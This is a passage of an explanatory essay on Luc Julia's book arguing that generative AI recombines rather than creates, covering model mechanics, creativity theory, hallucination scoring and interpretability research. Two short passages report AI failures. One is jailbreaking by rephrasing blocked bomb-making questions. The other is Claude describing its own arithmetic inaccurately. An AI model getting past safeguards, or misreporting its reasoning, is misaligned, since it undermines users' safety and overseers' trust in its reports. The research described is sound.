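# Luc Julia's "IA génératives, pas créatives": the argument that generative AI does not create

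## What is the book, and who wrote it?

*IA génératives, pas créatives* (2025) is a French book for general readers by the engineer Luc Julia. The title means "generative AIs, not creative ones". Generative AI is software, such as ChatGPT, that produces text, images, sound or code in response to a user's typed request (a prompt), using patterns learned from data. Julia's main claim is that this software creates nothing and instead recombines existing material. The subtitle, *L'intelligence artificielle n'existe (toujours) pas*, adds a second claim, that artificial intelligence "(still)" does not exist.

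### The two editions

Le Cherche Midi, a Paris publisher, published the book as a 272-page paperback on 7 May 2025. Wiley, an American publisher of academic and professional books, published an English edition, *The AI Illusion: Why Machines Aren't Creative*, in March 2026. The 192-page hardback reached American shops on 14 April. The English audiobook's copyright notice, "©2025 Le Cherche Midi", links it to the French text.

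The English edition has eighty fewer pages, but its pages are larger, so the page count alone does not show whether Wiley cut anything. The e-book of *The AI Illusion* has 301,740 characters, or roughly 50,000 words, so it is a short book.

The French and English editions differ most clearly in how their publishers present them. The French cover carries the claim that AI does not exist. Wiley dropped this from the title, though it appears in the longer sales text for the English e-book as the "strangest truth" about the technology. Le Cherche Midi addresses readers who are both excited and frightened by ChatGPT, while Wiley addresses technology professionals, business leaders, policymakers and curious general readers. Wiley also advertises the claim, absent from the French description, that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do most intellectual tasks that people can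 do, is "scientifically impossible with current approaches". In *5 Takeaways from The AI Illusion*, early reader Gisele El Khoury (2026) also recommended the book to language teachers and found it "technical but not difficult to understand".

### Luc Julia

Wiley promotes the book partly by citing Julia's "over 35 years' experience in the tech industry". Julia was born in Toulouse in 1966 and took a doctorate in computer science at the Paris engineering school now known as Télécom Paris. His career began in 1994, according to the school's notice *Luc Julia, world-renowned expert in artificial intelligence, joins Groupe Renault*, when he joined SRI International, a research institute in Silicon Valley. There he set up a centre for research on how people and computers interact. He worked on voice interfaces and helped create Nuance Communications, a speech recognition company, according to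 *Dr. Luc Julia*, a biography from ACM SIGGRAPH, the professional society for computer graphics.

He later became chief technologist at Hewlett-Packard, directed the voice assistant Siri at Apple, and ran innovation at Samsung from 2012 to 2021. The publicity for both editions emphasizes his standing in the industry, and Wiley's introduces him as a co-creator of Siri, a title that some critics dispute. After Samsung he became chief scientific officer of the carmaker Renault, where he oversaw research on AI, connectivity and software for the group's products. He has since left that post. Wiley's biographical note describes it in the past tense and El Khoury calls him its former holder, although Wiley's description of the book still lists it as his current job.

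Julia's career gave him first-hand knowledge of speech technology and of how large companies turn research into products. It is weaker support for his judgements on the newest systems, because his research at SRI belongs to an earlier generation of AI and he had left both Apple and Samsung before ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

Julia had written for the general public before. In *L'intelligence artificielle n'existe pas* (2019), produced with the novelist Ondine Khayat, he told the story of his path from a village near Toulouse to Silicon Valley. He also disputed popular fears about AI, blaming many of them on the name "artificial intelligence". An English edition, *There is no such thing as artificial intelligence*, followed in January 2020. The "(still)" in the 2025 subtitle refers to this earlier title.

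### How generative AI works

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. During training, the model reads a passage and assigns a probability to every word that could come next (strictly, every token, which is a word or a fragment of one). The training software then computes a penalty, usually −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. The penalty is close to zero if the model gave that word a probability of 90%, and more than forty times as large if it gave 1%. The software then slightly adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to make the penalty smaller. Over trillions of words, the numbers come to encode grammar, style and many facts, since all of these help with prediction.

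The model writes by making the same kind of prediction again and again. If the text so far is "The cat fell asleep on the", the model might give "sofa" a probability of 50%, "bed" 30%, "roof" 15% and "moon" 5% (numbers invented for this example). The software picks one word at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and feeds the longer text back into the model to get the next word. It repeats this until the answer is complete.

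Because of the lottery, the same prompt can lead to different answers. Developers can make the lottery less or more random with a setting called the temperature, *T*. The software raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, the chance that the cat falls asleep on the moon is less than 1%, and at 2 it is 12%. It is therefore easy to get surprising text from a language model, but that text may not be creative.

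Nothing in this loop checks whether a sentence is true, and Julia uses this to explain hallucinations, the false statements that a model presents as fact. In a passage that El Khoury quotes, Julia writes that the model has only "a sense of which words tend to appear together". He adds that training makes the problem worse, because admitting ignorance loses points while a plausible guess may gain some.

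Current models still produce text through the loop, but developers do more than train them on raw text. They train a model further on answers that human raters preferred, and on mathematics and programming problems whose solutions a computer can check. Many products also let the model search the web or run code before it answers. After the further training, the model's probabilities no longer simply mirror the text it started from, which complicates any claim that its output is a reshuffling of that text.

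Most image generators use a different method, diffusion. Developers take a large collection of captioned pictures and add random noise to each one in varying amounts, from a light speckle to pure static. They then train a network to estimate the added noise from the noisy picture and its caption. To make a new picture, the software starts from pure static. The network estimates the noise in it, using the user's prompt in place of the caption, and the software removes a little of the estimated noise. It repeats this step, often a few dozen times, as shapes and then details emerge. Starting from different static gives a different picture for the same prompt. Some newer generators instead build a picture piece by piece, much as a language model builds a sentence.

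### The five parts of the book

Julia divides *The AI Illusion* into five parts of very unequal length. The first is a twenty-page history of AI. He begins with the 1956 conference at Dartmouth College that gave the field its name, and asks whether anyone really invented AI there. He then covers the first "winter", when money and interest dried up, and the expert systems that revived the field by applying rules written by specialists. Next he describes machines' victories over human champions and the turn to machine learning, in which programs find patterns in data. He also spends several pages on failures and shortcomings, including Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users goaded into posting racist messages in 2016, and "autonomous" cars (the quotation marks are his).

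He told a similar story in a talk on 9 December 2025, of which a Paris school published notes, Franklin Paris' *Mythes et réalités des Intelligences Artificielles génératives* (2025). There he placed the first AI in 1642, when Blaise Pascal built a machine that could add and subtract. He described the later stages largely as growth in scale:

| Stage | Amount of data, according to Julia's talk |
|---|---|
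| Machine learning | 100,000 to 1 million items |
| Deep learning (from 2010) | 10 million to 100 million items |
| Generative AI (from 2020) | 1 billion to 1 trillion items |

On this account, the prompt was new for users and lets anyone ask for anything. Julia called AI a toolbox and compared it to a hammer, which is better than people at its job, though people still make the decisions. Starting the history with a calculator fits this view because it presents ChatGPT as the latest in a long line of tools.

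In Part II, Julia asks whether generative AI is the "holy grail" of technology, and answers with four weaknesses and six solutions. The first weakness is hallucination, illustrated by the case of Steven Schwartz, a New York lawyer who in 2023 submitted a court brief citing precedents that ChatGPT had made up. The others are inaccuracy, an inability to think, and jailbreaking, which means wording a prompt to get around a system's safeguards. In the talk, Julia gave the example of bomb-making, where developers blocked direct questions and users got past the block by rephrasing them.

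The first two solutions are forms of specialisation. A company can train a general model further on data from one field (fine-tuning), or it can have software fetch passages from trusted documents and give them to the model when it answers (retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG). Julia favours data that the user owns or trusts. He then discusses watermarks, which are hidden marks that let software recognise AI-made content, followed by open-source models and small models that run on a device instead of in a data centre. The sixth solution is hybrid AI, which combines today's statistical methods with the logical methods of expert systems, and Julia links it to "the end of GenAI". So he objects mainly to general-purpose systems and sees a future for narrower ones. He closes the part by calling AGI an inaccessible dream.

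The third part contains the "seven myths" that Wiley advertised, plus a "Myth Number 0" that Julia puts before them.

- Myth 0: AI is creative. Julia separates two senses of the word "create", asks whether a person can be creative with an AI, and maintains that AI will never innovate. He also compares AI with Auto-Tune, the software that corrects a singer's pitch.
- Myth 1: AI understands what it tells people and can reflect on it. This is the longest of the eight. Julia blames a human cognitive bias for the impression of understanding and goes through three phases of understanding language. El Khoury reports the core of it as a difference between modelling a language, which he grants to the machines, and understanding it.
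- Myth 2: AIs are inexplicable black boxes. He argues that people confuse the unexpected with the inexplicable, and brings in fractals, the endlessly detailed shapes that can arise from simple formulas, through the mathematician Gaston Julia.
- Myth 3: AI will kill everyone. The material includes *Terminator*, an *Avengers* film and a story about an American military drone.
- Myth 4: AI is objective. Julia holds that bias is inherent in AI, and that companies build these systems for profit.
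- Myth 5: AI will destroy jobs on a large scale. He compares it with earlier technological revolutions and calls it the least job-destroying of them.
- Myth 6: AI can learn anything. Here he takes up the old philosophical debate over innate and acquired knowledge, by way of Descartes and the Enlightenment.
- Myth 7: AI cares and does everything right. The hammer returns, with the question whether a hammer can be ethical.

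The myth behind the book's title, that generative AI is creative, takes up only about seven pages, compared with twelve for the myth that it understands. But the two depend on each other, because it is easier to describe a system's output as mere rearrangement if the system understands nothing of what it writes.

Part IV, on what AI will change in people's lives, is as long as the part on myths. It starts with the electricity and water used to train, run and cool generative AI systems, which Julia calls an ecological disaster. He then discusses "AI washing", or passing off a product as AI to attract money, and the possible end of an investment bubble. His position on law is "Regulate, Yes; Ban, No", though he thinks some applications deserve a ban. He examines the European Union's data protection rules and its AI Act, and faults regulators for neglecting ecology. The rest of the part covers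 disputes over training data, fake news, deepfakes, emotion detectors, hacking, the effect on teaching, and the risk that a few companies end up with a monopoly.

The part on "our future with AI" is only four pages long and makes three proposals, all about reducing consumption: build more frugal systems, write rules that encourage people to use less, and give up unnecessary uses. According to El Khoury, Julia ends the book by arguing that present methods will not achieve AGI, even with more data or computing power.

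## Does generative AI create, or only recombine?

### The argument

Julia argues that generative models extract statistical patterns from huge collections of text and images that people made, then recombine those patterns to answer a user's prompt. He concludes, in El Khoury's summary, that such tools "do not produce anything genuinely new".

Julia credits the user with whatever does seem new. In his December 2025 talk, he said that AI generates while the human creates through the prompt, and Franklin Paris's notes list the Mona Lisa as Julia's example. To take a made-up case, someone who asks an image generator for the Mona Lisa waiting for a night bus has had an idea, and the software has carried it out.

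The first two steps describe the software fairly, apart from the later rounds of training that move a model away from its original text. But the conclusion follows only if recombining existing material never amounts to creating. Wiley relies on this premise when it advertises Julia's book by calling the outputs "impressive but ultimately derivative". Mark Knell also relies on it in *The Creativity Illusion*, where he writes that "AI does not create; it reorganizes." Yet the economist Joseph Schumpeter, on whom Knell draws, described innovation itself as the carrying out of new combinations. In *Et l'IA créa*, Raphaël Doan (2026) accepts that models are statistical algorithms trained on existing data but denies that they hold only "frozen knowledge". Doan has written and illustrated an alternative history with AI, in which Rome never fell.

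### Definitions of creativity

Researchers usually call something creative if it is new and valuable. The philosopher Margaret Boden, in *The Creative Mind* (1990), distinguished three kinds of creativity. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as poets do with metaphors. Exploratory creativity works within an accepted style or set of rules to find things nobody had noticed, as when a composer writes a new fugue. Transformational creativity changes the rules, so that people can have ideas that were impossible before. Nineteenth-century mathematicians did this when they developed new geometries by dropping Euclid's assumption about parallel lines.

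On Boden's account, recombination is one kind of creativity, so Julia's missing premise is false as it stands. He could make the narrower claim that models never transform anything. Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, made a similar claim in August 2026. According to Lisa Imperatrice (2026), in *« Les IA ne savent pas sauter »* ("AIs can't jump"), he thinks current models cannot make the intellectual "leap" behind a really new idea. That would be a serious limit, but most human work that people call creative does not involve such a leap either.

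Another defense of the premise is that creating requires an intention. Hugo Caselles-Dupré, co-founder of the AI art collective Obvious, argues in Sorbonne University's *When art meets artificial intelligence* that art depends on a person's desire to express a message and connect with an audience, and that algorithms for now have no intent. Cameron Shackell, of Queensland University of Technology, reaches a similar conclusion by distinguishing ideas that are new to one person from ideas that are new in history. Shackell describes the historical kind as an individual thinking something that nobody has thought before, and says generative AI belongs in neither category. Because this definition requires thinking, anyone who denies that software thinks must agree that it doesn't qualify, whatever it produces.

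These definitions are reasonable, but they make the recombination argument unnecessary. If creating requires an intention, a machine without one does not create, whether or not its outputs recombine existing work.

Giuseppe Longo's *La créativité du vivant face à l'émergence des corrélations* develops the case further. Longo, a mathematician, starts from hurricanes and clouds. Their shapes are unpredictable and always new, but they are not creative, even when a cloud happens to look like an elephant. Longo argues that a language model's sentences emerge in much the same way, from a search for strong correlations in an immense network of words, with some randomness added. Readers find sense in them because people wrote the sentences from which the network was built. Longo thinks real novelty requires a history and something at stake. A jazz singer who dares a new variation on a standard takes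 a risk in front of an audience. The astronomers who decided to view the solar system from the Sun could not have deduced that viewpoint from their data.

Longo also counts biological evolution as a producer of novelty, which makes it harder to separate creation from recombination. Evolution has no intentions. It shuffles and miscopies genes, and the environment eliminates most of the failures. If Longo is right about evolution, random variation on old material can produce real novelty as long as something selects among the results. Longo would answer that novelty begins with organisms acting in the world, which a text generator does not do. But this answer again depends on what kind of thing the producer is, so it supports Julia's conclusion but not his reason for it.

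### How little new wording proves

ChatGPT constantly writes sentences that nobody has written before, but this is a weak reply to Julia because almost any process with some randomness would do the same. If a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, possible passages of 20 tokens, roughly the length of a sentence. Longo puts the training data of GPT-4, a 2023 model, at 13 trillion tokens, so it contained at most about 10¹³ different passages of that length. Nearly all the 10⁹⁴ possible passages are gibberish, but even if only ten tokens made sense at each step, there would be 10²⁰ sensible passages, several million for every one in the data.

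In the proposal for the Dartmouth conference, which launched AI as a field, Nathaniel Rochester wondered whether some randomness could make a machine creative. C2DH, a history centre in Luxembourg, recounts this in *Creativy and AI* (2024) and adds that the randomness had to be controlled so that the output stayed relevant. Longo says that developers of modern systems added a random draw to make people believe that the machine is creative.

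Most contexts of even 20 tokens have never occurred before, which also counts against a literal reading of Julia's claim. UBC's *Why AI can't take over creative writing* likens text generation to "plagiarism, one word at a time", where choosing a probable next word is like finding an earlier text with a similar context and copying the word that came next. But a model usually has no exact match to look up, so it needs some way of telling which earlier contexts resemble the new one in the respects that matter. In the middle of a mathematical proof, judging that resemblance is a large part of the work of continuing the argument.

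### Sameness and copying

Julia's argument gets better support from what models write when a request has no single right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Liwei Jiang and colleagues (2025) gathered about 26,000 real requests of this kind and studied how language models respond. Each model tended to repeat itself, and models from different companies also gave very similar answers. In one test, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time. The answers formed two main groups, a large one describing time as a river and a smaller one describing it as a weaver. The researchers had left the temperature at 1, so the models were choosing words with their normal degree of randomness.

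Longo's account predicts this. He argues that a search for probable continuations pulls towards the average and yields a kind of mechanised common sense. The result weakens the case for calling chatbot prose creative, because the thousandth river metaphor adds very little. But it does not show that models cannot produce other metaphors. Many people would also start with the river, and a user who rejects the first twenty metaphors may get a better one.

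Outright copying is more direct evidence. In his talk, Julia said that many outputs come very close to an original document, and connected this with lawsuits such as those of the *New York Times* against OpenAI and Getty Images against Stability AI. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), A. Feder Cooper and colleagues measured how closely models reproduce books. They gave a model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. For Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, that probability was above 50% for passages covering about 42% of the first Harry Potter novel. Chance cannot explain this, because a model must give the right token a probability of almost 99% at each step on average to reach 50% over 50 tokens. The same model had memorised far less of most other books.

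Models sometimes reproduce their training data, mainly where a text is famous and the data contain many copies or quotations of it. These cases fit the first half of Julia's argument but are a problem for the second. He also said in the talk that what people generate with AI belongs to them. But when a user types the opening of a chapter and the model returns the rest of the page, neither has created anything.

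### New pictures and creativity tests

For images, there is a theory of what recombination consists of, and the recombination is quite literal. In *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, Mason Kamb and Surya Ganguli (2025) begin by noting that an image generator that had learned to remove noise perfectly would only reproduce its training pictures, because those are the only pictures that were under the noise in training. Real networks produce new ones, so they must be removing noise imperfectly in some useful way.

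Kamb and Ganguli found the cause in two restrictions that designers build into a common type of network. Such a network cleans up each spot using only a small area around it, and it treats a given pattern the same way anywhere in the picture. One corner of the emerging image can therefore come to resemble part of one training picture while the neighbouring area comes to resemble part of another. The result is a mosaic of small, familiar patches in an arrangement that no training picture has. Kamb and Ganguli expressed this in equations that predicted, without any training, the pictures that small trained networks would make from given static. The predictions matched closely, with a typical *r*² (a measure of fit on which 1 is perfect) of about 0.9 or higher. The theory also accounts for the extra fingers and limbs in early AI images, because each patch of a hand can look right even when the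 hand has six fingers.

The theory strongly supports Julia's claim that these machines recombine. But it also explains how they produce new images, and the number of possible mosaics grows exponentially with the number of patches. The theory covers small networks and simple pictures, and it fits less well when a network can relate distant parts of an image to each other, as most current generators can.

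In *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models*, Antoine Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues (2026) compared several models with about 100,000 people, using tests designed for people. The main test asks for ten nouns that are as different from one another as possible, and software scores the list by how far apart the words are in meaning. GPT-4 beat the human average, but the more creative half of the participants, taken together, outscored every model, and the top tenth did so by a wider margin. The best people also outperformed the models on creative writing tasks, such as haiku and short stories.

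This is weaker evidence against Julia than it may seem. The test rewards distance between words, and GPT-4 scored higher when its temperature was raised, a setting that makes word choice more random. The test can therefore count added randomness as creativity. Psychologists use it because people who do well on it also tend to do well on other creative tasks, but that link may not hold for software. On the other hand, the models in the study are now old, so the results may not reflect what newer ones can do.

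### Two results in mathematics

Mathematics is a better test of the claim, because a proof is either valid or not and specialists know what was proved before. One example is Claude's 2026 work on the Riemann hypothesis, according to which the important zeros of a function closely tied to the prime numbers all lie on one line. Mathematicians had proved this for at least 41.6% of the zeros. Anthropic, which makes Claude, reports that the model raised the figure to 67.2% by combining two recent lines of work with a paper from 2000. The new step, in Anthropic's account, was to treat the contributions of zeros on and off the line together. An AI-assisted proof of the whole hypothesis superseded this result in November 2026, but it still shows that combining published results can produce a new theorem.

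The invariant subspace problem is a harder case for Julia. When a globe spins, every point moves except those on the axis. The axis is an invariant subspace because the rotation carries it into itself. In any finite number of dimensions, every linear transformation has such a line if the coordinates can be complex numbers. Mathematicians wanted to know what happens in Hilbert space, which has infinitely many dimensions. A point there is an endless list of numbers whose squared sizes add up to a finite total.

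Take the rule that shifts every list one place to the right and puts a zero in front. It leaves no line in place, but it carries the set of all lists that begin with zero into itself, so that set is an invariant subspace. The question was whether every such rule, or operator, must have one, as long as it does not stretch lists without limit. (The single point zero and the whole space do not count, and the subspace must contain its own limits.)

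Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) recounts the history of the invariant subspace problem. Aronszajn and Smith proved in 1954 that the answer is yes for one well-behaved class of operators, and Victor Lomonosov extended their result in 1973. In the 1980s Per Enflo and Charles Read found counterexamples in more general spaces, but not in Hilbert space. Carl Cowen and Eva Gallardo announced in 2013 that the answer is yes for Hilbert space, but withdrew their proof after a gap emerged within days. In 2023 Enflo also argued that the answer is yes.

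Generative AI does more than recombine. On 2 December 2026 Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed "Claude, Anthropic", which constructs an operator on Hilbert space with no invariant subspace. An internal research model had found the proof on 14 November, and Anthropic's researchers read it, confirmed it and helped to improve the writing. The construction starts with operators on finite-dimensional spaces that send every vector to zero when applied enough times. Claude extended larger and larger blocks of this kind into a sequence of operators and took the limit. If the limit had an invariant subspace, a contradiction would follow.

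Claude built on a construction by OpenAI, which it read on 5 November while working on the problem. OpenAI had used the construction in October for a more modest goal, an operator without *hyperinvariant* subspaces. These are subspaces that stay in place under every operator that commutes with the original one (two operators commute if applying them in either order gives the same result). OpenAI kept its blocks apart with projections that commute with the operator. This could not solve the full problem, because the vectors that such a projection maps onto form an invariant subspace. Claude instead linked copies of the same block through small disturbances.

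The proof also exists in a form that a computer can check. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) rebuilt it independently, ran it through three proof checkers and confirmed that the formal statement concerns Hilbert space rather than a more general space. The mathematician Cătălin Badea has published a step-by-step explanation.

Citing earlier work by Reinhard Oldenburg, Longo wrote that language models cannot produce proofs by contradiction, because these require longer chains of connections than present methods allow. Claude's proof refutes this claim, since it is by contradiction. Longo also wrote that every new proof in mathematics requires inventing new concepts and structures, and by that standard Claude must have invented some.

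The other result is about multiplying matrices, which are square grids of numbers. The school method needs about *n*³ steps for two grids with *n* rows, so doubling *n* requires eight times as many steps. Decades of work had lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many researchers expected it to reach 2 eventually. An AI-generated proof in November 2026 showed that the lowest possible exponent is 9/4, as *Avances matemáticos de ayer y hoy* (2026) reported. With that exponent, doubling *n* multiplies the work by about 4.8.

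Whether results like these count as recombination depends on what the word means. If it means assembling passages from the training data, it doesn't fit. Nobody had published Claude's operator, and the literature of 2023 included two papers, by Enflo and by Charles Neville, arguing that no such operator exists. Likewise, a model that echoed prevailing opinion on matrices would have answered 2. If recombination means putting known ideas together in a new way, it describes Claude's proof well, but it describes Lomonosov's theorem and most of what mathematicians publish equally well. It therefore gives no reason to call Lomonosov's theorem creative and Claude's proof not. In a looser sense, everything a trained network produces is recombination because training shaped the network. No output could count against that claim, so outputs can't be evidence for it either.

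In Boden's terms, Claude's proof seems to be combinational and exploratory. It answers an old question with tools specialists recognise, but does not give mathematics a new perspective comparable to the Sun-centred model of the solar system. The proof therefore does not refute Zahavy's doubt about the leap.

### Who chose the goal?

Julia's best reply is to extend his point about prompts, since choosing a good problem is itself a creative act. People posed the invariant subspace problem, decided that it mattered and built a machine to work on it. Similarly, in July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge chose to work on the decades-old Jacobian conjecture and used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that mathematicians had believed the conjecture to be true.

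The reply is right about who sets the agenda, but that does not show that generative AI doesn't create. Mathematicians do not credit a proof to whoever posed the problem. Lomonosov's theorem is considered his own creation, even though he did not pose the invariant subspace problem. Sometimes the human contribution is also very small. Simon Willison (2026) describes a project in which Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, spent 60 hours looking for weaknesses in cryptography, at an estimated cost of $100,000. The humans mainly encouraged it not to give up and told it to find something worth publishing, which gave it a goal but hardly any ideas.

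If people create through their prompts, as Julia argues, even a novel generated by a chatbot has a human creator, a consequence that many of his readers might dislike. In autumn 2026 the Académie Goncourt, which awards France's best-known literary prize, dropped Thélyson Orélien's novel *C'était ça ou mourir* from its selection. Iniz Becker (2026), in *De la page blanche à la génération de pixels*, reports that the academy cited an analysis attributing most of the text to AI, and that Orélien, with his publisher's backing, says he wrote it himself. If Julia is right, the academy's reason for dropping the book is much weaker. Jim Gabaret (2026), in *C'était ça ou ne pas créer ?*, draws on the theory of authorship to ask why using AI should rule out artistic creation, since critics have long contested the idea that an author has sole command of a work.

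Much depends on how much the prompts specify. A writer who specifies the plot, rejects drafts and rewrites scenes has made most of the choices that matter, while someone who types one line and receives three hundred pages has made almost none. Even the first writer's control is imperfect, because language models are extremely sensitive to small changes in a prompt, a problem that *Assistance not usurpation* lists among the obstacles to working with them.

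## Why does the book say that AI "still" does not exist?

The subtitle of Julia's book combines three claims, any of which could be true while the others are false. Julia thinks that the founders of the field gave it a misleading name, that current language models do not understand, reason or have any concept of truth, and that present methods will never lead to AGI.

### The name

In his 2019 book, Julia traces the "misnomer" to the 1956 Dartmouth conference. The organisers, including John McCarthy, proposed that ten men spend two months studying the conjecture that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence. They made progress on what became expert systems but did not work out how to simulate intelligence. Julia calls the word a "sham" because it describes what people wished computers could do. According to Colombain (2019), in *Luc Julia : "L'intelligence artificielle n'existe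 pas et la voiture autonome n'existera jamais"*, the founders also used the idea to win the research money they needed. Julia blamed the name for inflated promises and the fear of robots, and warned that a third AI winter threatened the field, but a boom followed.

Much of his argument is about how differently machines and people learn. He imagines a program that counts an animal's paws and detects scales. After training on dogs and snakes, it can sort new dogs and snakes, but it rates a crocodile as about 50% likely to be a dog and 50% likely to be a snake. He says that a program needs about 100,000 pictures to recognise cats with 95% accuracy, while a child needs two. He sees this difference even in the 2016 victory of Google's AlphaGo over the Go champion Lee Sedol, because the program used strategies that were "not at all human".

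Julia says in Interactions' *Targeting intelligent AI regulation* that the AI that does not exist "is the one that works like ours". In IEN Europe's *Artificial Intelligence is a Fantasy*, he describes it as the AI of the media and cinema. He accepts that AI tools exist and often outperform people. ActuIA reports that he would call them "augmented intelligence", which keeps the initials and emphasizes the person using the tool. On this reading, the subtitle is easy to defend, but readers learn little from it about what machines can do, because a machine could beat people at every task without working as a human mind does.

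The philosopher Thibaut Giraud made Julia's 2019 book one of his main targets in *La Parole aux machines* (2025), according to Anselin's *Robots parleurs*. Giraud accuses some defenders of human uniqueness of announcing a bold thesis, then retreating to a much weaker one when challenged. The charge fits Julia's subtitle fairly well, since the claim that AI does not exist sells books, but in interviews Julia defends the weaker claim that AI does not work like a human mind.

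In his December 2025 talk, Julia explained the name differently. According to Franklin Paris's notes, he said that "intelligence" is an ambiguous word used here to mean information, so a statistical model built from data has nothing intelligent about it. This does not fit the Dartmouth proposal, which he had quoted at length in 2019. The proposal aimed to make machines use language, form concepts and solve problems that only people could then solve. It used "intelligence" in the ordinary sense, as Julia himself assumed when he criticized it for promising too much.

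Even if they did promise too much, a field can take its name from its goal. The search for extraterrestrial intelligence has found none, yet few people call its name a sham. The label also doesn't affect performance. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, would have won whether or not people called it AI.

Whether AI exists also depends on the definition. The mathematician Cédric Villani, who wrote a report on AI for the French president in 2018, found the term so hard to define that he settled for a "pseudo-definition". As he recalls in Regards' *L'IA rend fou*, he counted as AI any electronic technique that automates a task people would have thought only humans could do. AI plainly exists in that sense. *L'IA n'existe pas*, a set of slides with almost the same title as Julia's first book, instead argues that without an agreed definition, there is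 little point in asking whether ChatGPT is intelligent. The same objection applies to claiming that it isn't.

In 2019 Julia was writing about chess programs, image classifiers and simple chatbots, each of which did one job, and he already said that such systems "don't invent anything new". The word "still" extends this claim to ChatGPT and its successors, so new evidence about them can overturn it. These models fit his picture of a toolbox less well, however, because one model can now translate a letter, write a program and prove a theorem.

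### Hallucination and truth

Julia gives two explanations for hallucinations. In the passage that El Khoury quotes, he writes that AI "lacks an internal mechanism to distinguish true from false statements" and that training discourages it from admitting ignorance. These explanations call for different remedies. Developers should reward honesty if a model can tell what it knows, but doing so will not help much if it can't.

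Adam Tauman Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, analysed the problem in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which appeared between the two editions of Julia's book. They start with facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. A model can learn spelling from patterns in text, but it can't work out a date of birth from a person's name. They showed that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model that has only been trained to predict text should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, it gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

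Further training could teach a model to say "I don't know", but most tests of AI don't reward it for doing so. They award 1 point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Saying "I don't know" therefore earns nothing, rather than losing points as Julia puts it. A guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, so guessing scores better on average than "I don't know" whenever it has any chance of being right.

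Kalai and colleagues propose subtracting points for errors and stating the penalty in the question. With a 3-point penalty, a guess that has probability *p* of being correct earns *p* − 3(1 − *p*) points on average, which is above zero only when *p* is greater than 75%.

| Chance that the guess is right | Average score if errors cost nothing | Average score if errors cost 3 points |
|---|---|---|
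| 30% | 0.3 | −1.8 |
| 60% | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.6 |

With a penalty of *k* points for an error, guessing is worthwhile only above a confidence of *k*/(*k* + 1). A test designer who wants 90% confidence should therefore deduct 9 points for an error.

OpenAI illustrated the effect with two of its own models on a test of short factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, answered nearly everything and got 24% right and 75% wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini declined to answer about half the questions and got 22% right and 26% wrong. The older model comes out slightly ahead under the usual scoring. With a 3-point penalty for each wrong answer, the older model would score −201 per hundred questions and the newer one −56.

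These results support what Julia says about training but weaken his claim that models have no way to tell true from false. If the newer model had declined questions at random, it should have lost about half its correct answers too. It apparently had some indication of which answers were likely to be wrong, although a comparison between two models cannot prove this.

Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found such an indication inside Claude 3.5 Haiku (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025). When a user asks a question, a pattern of activity that leads to "I can't answer" switches on by default. A familiar name, such as that of the basketball player Michael Jordan, activates a second pattern that suppresses the first. The first pattern stays on for an invented person, Michael Batkin. When the researchers artificially activated the second pattern, the model replied that Batkin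 played chess.

Julia's account is therefore too simple, though partly right. The mechanism responds to familiarity, and a model can recognise a name without having the right fact about the person. Lindsey and colleagues think some ordinary hallucinations happen when the model recognises a name and wrongly suppresses the refusal.

### Do models understand?

Julia accepts that these systems can model a language but denies that they understand it. El Khoury adds that they lack a model of how words refer to the world. Giraud's best counterexample, in Anselin's summary, is a language model that developers trained only on written records of chess games. Some of its artificial neurons still came to respond to whether a piece stood on a particular square. When researchers changed the values of those neurons, the model played moves that made sense if the piece was missing.

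The intervention showed that the model used the information to choose its moves, whereas a correlation alone could be an accident. Julia's phrase "a sense of which words tend to appear together" is a poor description of a program that keeps track of a board it has never seen. However, chess is a small closed world, and the model still made some mistakes.

Lindsey and colleagues did similar experiments on ordinary language. They asked Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model activated a representation of Texas, then one of Austin. When they replaced the Texas pattern with one for California, the answer changed to Sacramento. This is a short piece of reasoning with an intermediate step that appears in neither the question nor the answer.

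The same research gives reasons for caution. What a model writes about its own reasoning can be false even when its answer is right. To add 36 and 59, Claude used one pathway to estimate the total and another to work out the last digit, but when asked how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, as schools teach. The researchers' method also gave satisfying explanations for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

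How much this proves depends partly on a philosophical dispute. Giraud is a functionalist, meaning he defines a mental state by the role it plays, whatever material carries it out. The best-known argument against this view is John Searle's "Chinese room", in which a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers Chinese messages by following a rule book. Readers outside think someone inside understands Chinese, but the person does not. Giraud replies that Searle considers only one component, and that any understanding would belong to the whole system of person, rules and room.

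Anselin is not fully convinced. He doubts that we should speak of a model's "values" if, as Giraud says, models simulate speakers without having intentions of their own. He also regrets that Giraud does not discuss philosophers who tie thought to a living body. Chess experiments cannot settle these objections, which concern experience and intention. But Julia also makes the more ordinary claim that models cannot reason and have only learned which words go together, and the experiments contradict that.

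### Can present methods lead to AGI?

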